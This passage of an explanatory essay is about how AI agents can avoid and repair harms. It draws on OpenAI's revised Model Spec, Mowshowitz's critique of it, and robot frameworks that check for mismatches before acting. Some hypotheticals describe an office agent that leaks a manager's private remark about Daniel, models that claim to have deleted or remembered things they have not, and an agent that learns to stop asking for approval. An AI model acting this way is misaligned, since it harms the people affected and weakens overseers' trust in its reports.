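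Much of OpenAI's guidance concerns what a model should do before it acts. It lists sending an email among the side effects a model should control, and it prefers steps that the model can reverse without the user's help. Before a sensitive or irreversible action, the model should make clear what information it will send and who will receive it. OpenAI gives the example of a harmful wrong assumption that sends a text meant for a user's spouse to an ex. An agent that followed this guidance would first have shown the manager her remark next to Daniel's name.

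OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which should be relevant when a user complains about a mistake the model never made. It also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which bears on what an agent can honestly promise.

A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI added a default on social norms. By this standard, the hospital robot should be expected to knock even if nobody has mentioned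 it.

The revision is also close to the office case. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a principle called contextual integrity, under which information that suits a private reply may not belong in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model mustn't reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The model also mustn't claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. This second rule applies both to the patient's images and to an agent that promises to remember a lesson.

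In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example may be one of these. The decision would be harder if the manager's notes recorded that Daniel was handing over half his work because he was struggling. The team would need to know about the handover, but explaining it fully would humiliate Daniel, and a vague account could mislead them.

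Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though this may make little practical difference. Under a new section on oversight, models should accept correction and shutdown and point out evidence that something has gone wrong with them.

In Mowshowitz's comparison, the constitution that guides Anthropic's Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules. A rule such as "stop and alert a human" has the advantage that investigators can check afterwards whether the agent followed it. Good character might help more in situations that no rule covers. Experiments on trust repair haven't compared the two approaches.

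Models also don't reliably follow their developers' written guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec. Those models are older than GPT-6, and an overall score doesn't show how they behave after a mistake.

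In both cases, the 2025 guidance doesn't ensure that the person harmed is told, because neither the patient nor Daniel is the agent's user. The agent should by default avoid misleading them, but its duty to volunteer information is mainly to the user. It also mustn't act as a whistleblower, so if the manager decided to say nothing to Daniel, the agent would have to accept her decision. The guidance would even let her instruct it to mislead him if he asked, although this might breach OpenAI's separate usage policies. An organisation that uses such agents therefore needs its own rule about who tells the people the agents harm.

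### Designing the repair in advance

In 2023, some of Harland's group used the Act-Assess-Apologise framework to build an agent that links signs that a user is upset to their likely cause. In the hospital, a robot like this could connect the patient's shout with the opened door. It would change its behaviour as well as apologise, whereas a language model can write "I'll knock next time" without anything else changing.

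But the framework depends on the agent noticing that someone is upset. If the patient had been asleep, the robot would have had nothing to react to and would have kept entering rooms unannounced. The office agent would have a harder time noticing than the robot, because Daniel might close the email and say nothing to anyone. The agent might also learn from the wrong person, such as a manager who is annoyed at having to approve every update and teaches it to stop asking.

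*WSM-Aware HRI* describes a framework in which the robot checks for a "world-state mismatch" (WSM) before it acts. A mismatch is a conflict between the assumptions behind an instruction and what the robot can establish about its surroundings. In this framework, "repair" means resolving the mismatch before it does harm, not restoring trust afterwards.

A language model first states the assumptions behind an instruction. One assumption behind "Take lunch to room 12" is that the robot is allowed to go in now. The model then suggests a possible kind of mismatch and what evidence would settle it. The five kinds are faulty logic in the instruction, physical properties of objects, the order of events, social or ethical norms, and conflicts between users. The robot checks the assumption against its own sensors and outside sources, such as smart devices, access records or the hospital's policies.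 Depending on the result, it can go ahead, ask a question, refuse, propose something safer or help the people involved resolve a conflict.

A record that a nurse had started washing the patient in room 12 would be enough to make the robot wait. It would also show a conflict between the kitchen staff, who want the meal delivered hot, and the nurse, who wants the door shut. An important safeguard is that the final decision doesn't depend on the language model's output alone.

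The researchers designed the framework for robots, but an office agent could use the same procedure. The instruction "Send the update to the team" presupposes that every recipient may read everything in the update. Software could test this by comparing the recipients with the people who have access to each source, and it would find that Daniel had no access to the manager's notes. This check would be crude. Managers often share facts from private notes on purpose, so the agent would also have to ask the manager about some harmless sentences.

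Neither framework has much evidence yet. The 2023 agent has been tested only with simulated users. *WSM-Aware HRI* tested whether its system could identify mismatches in ten everyday cases. The system gave the expected results, but they don't show whether patients would trust a robot more for waiting at the door.
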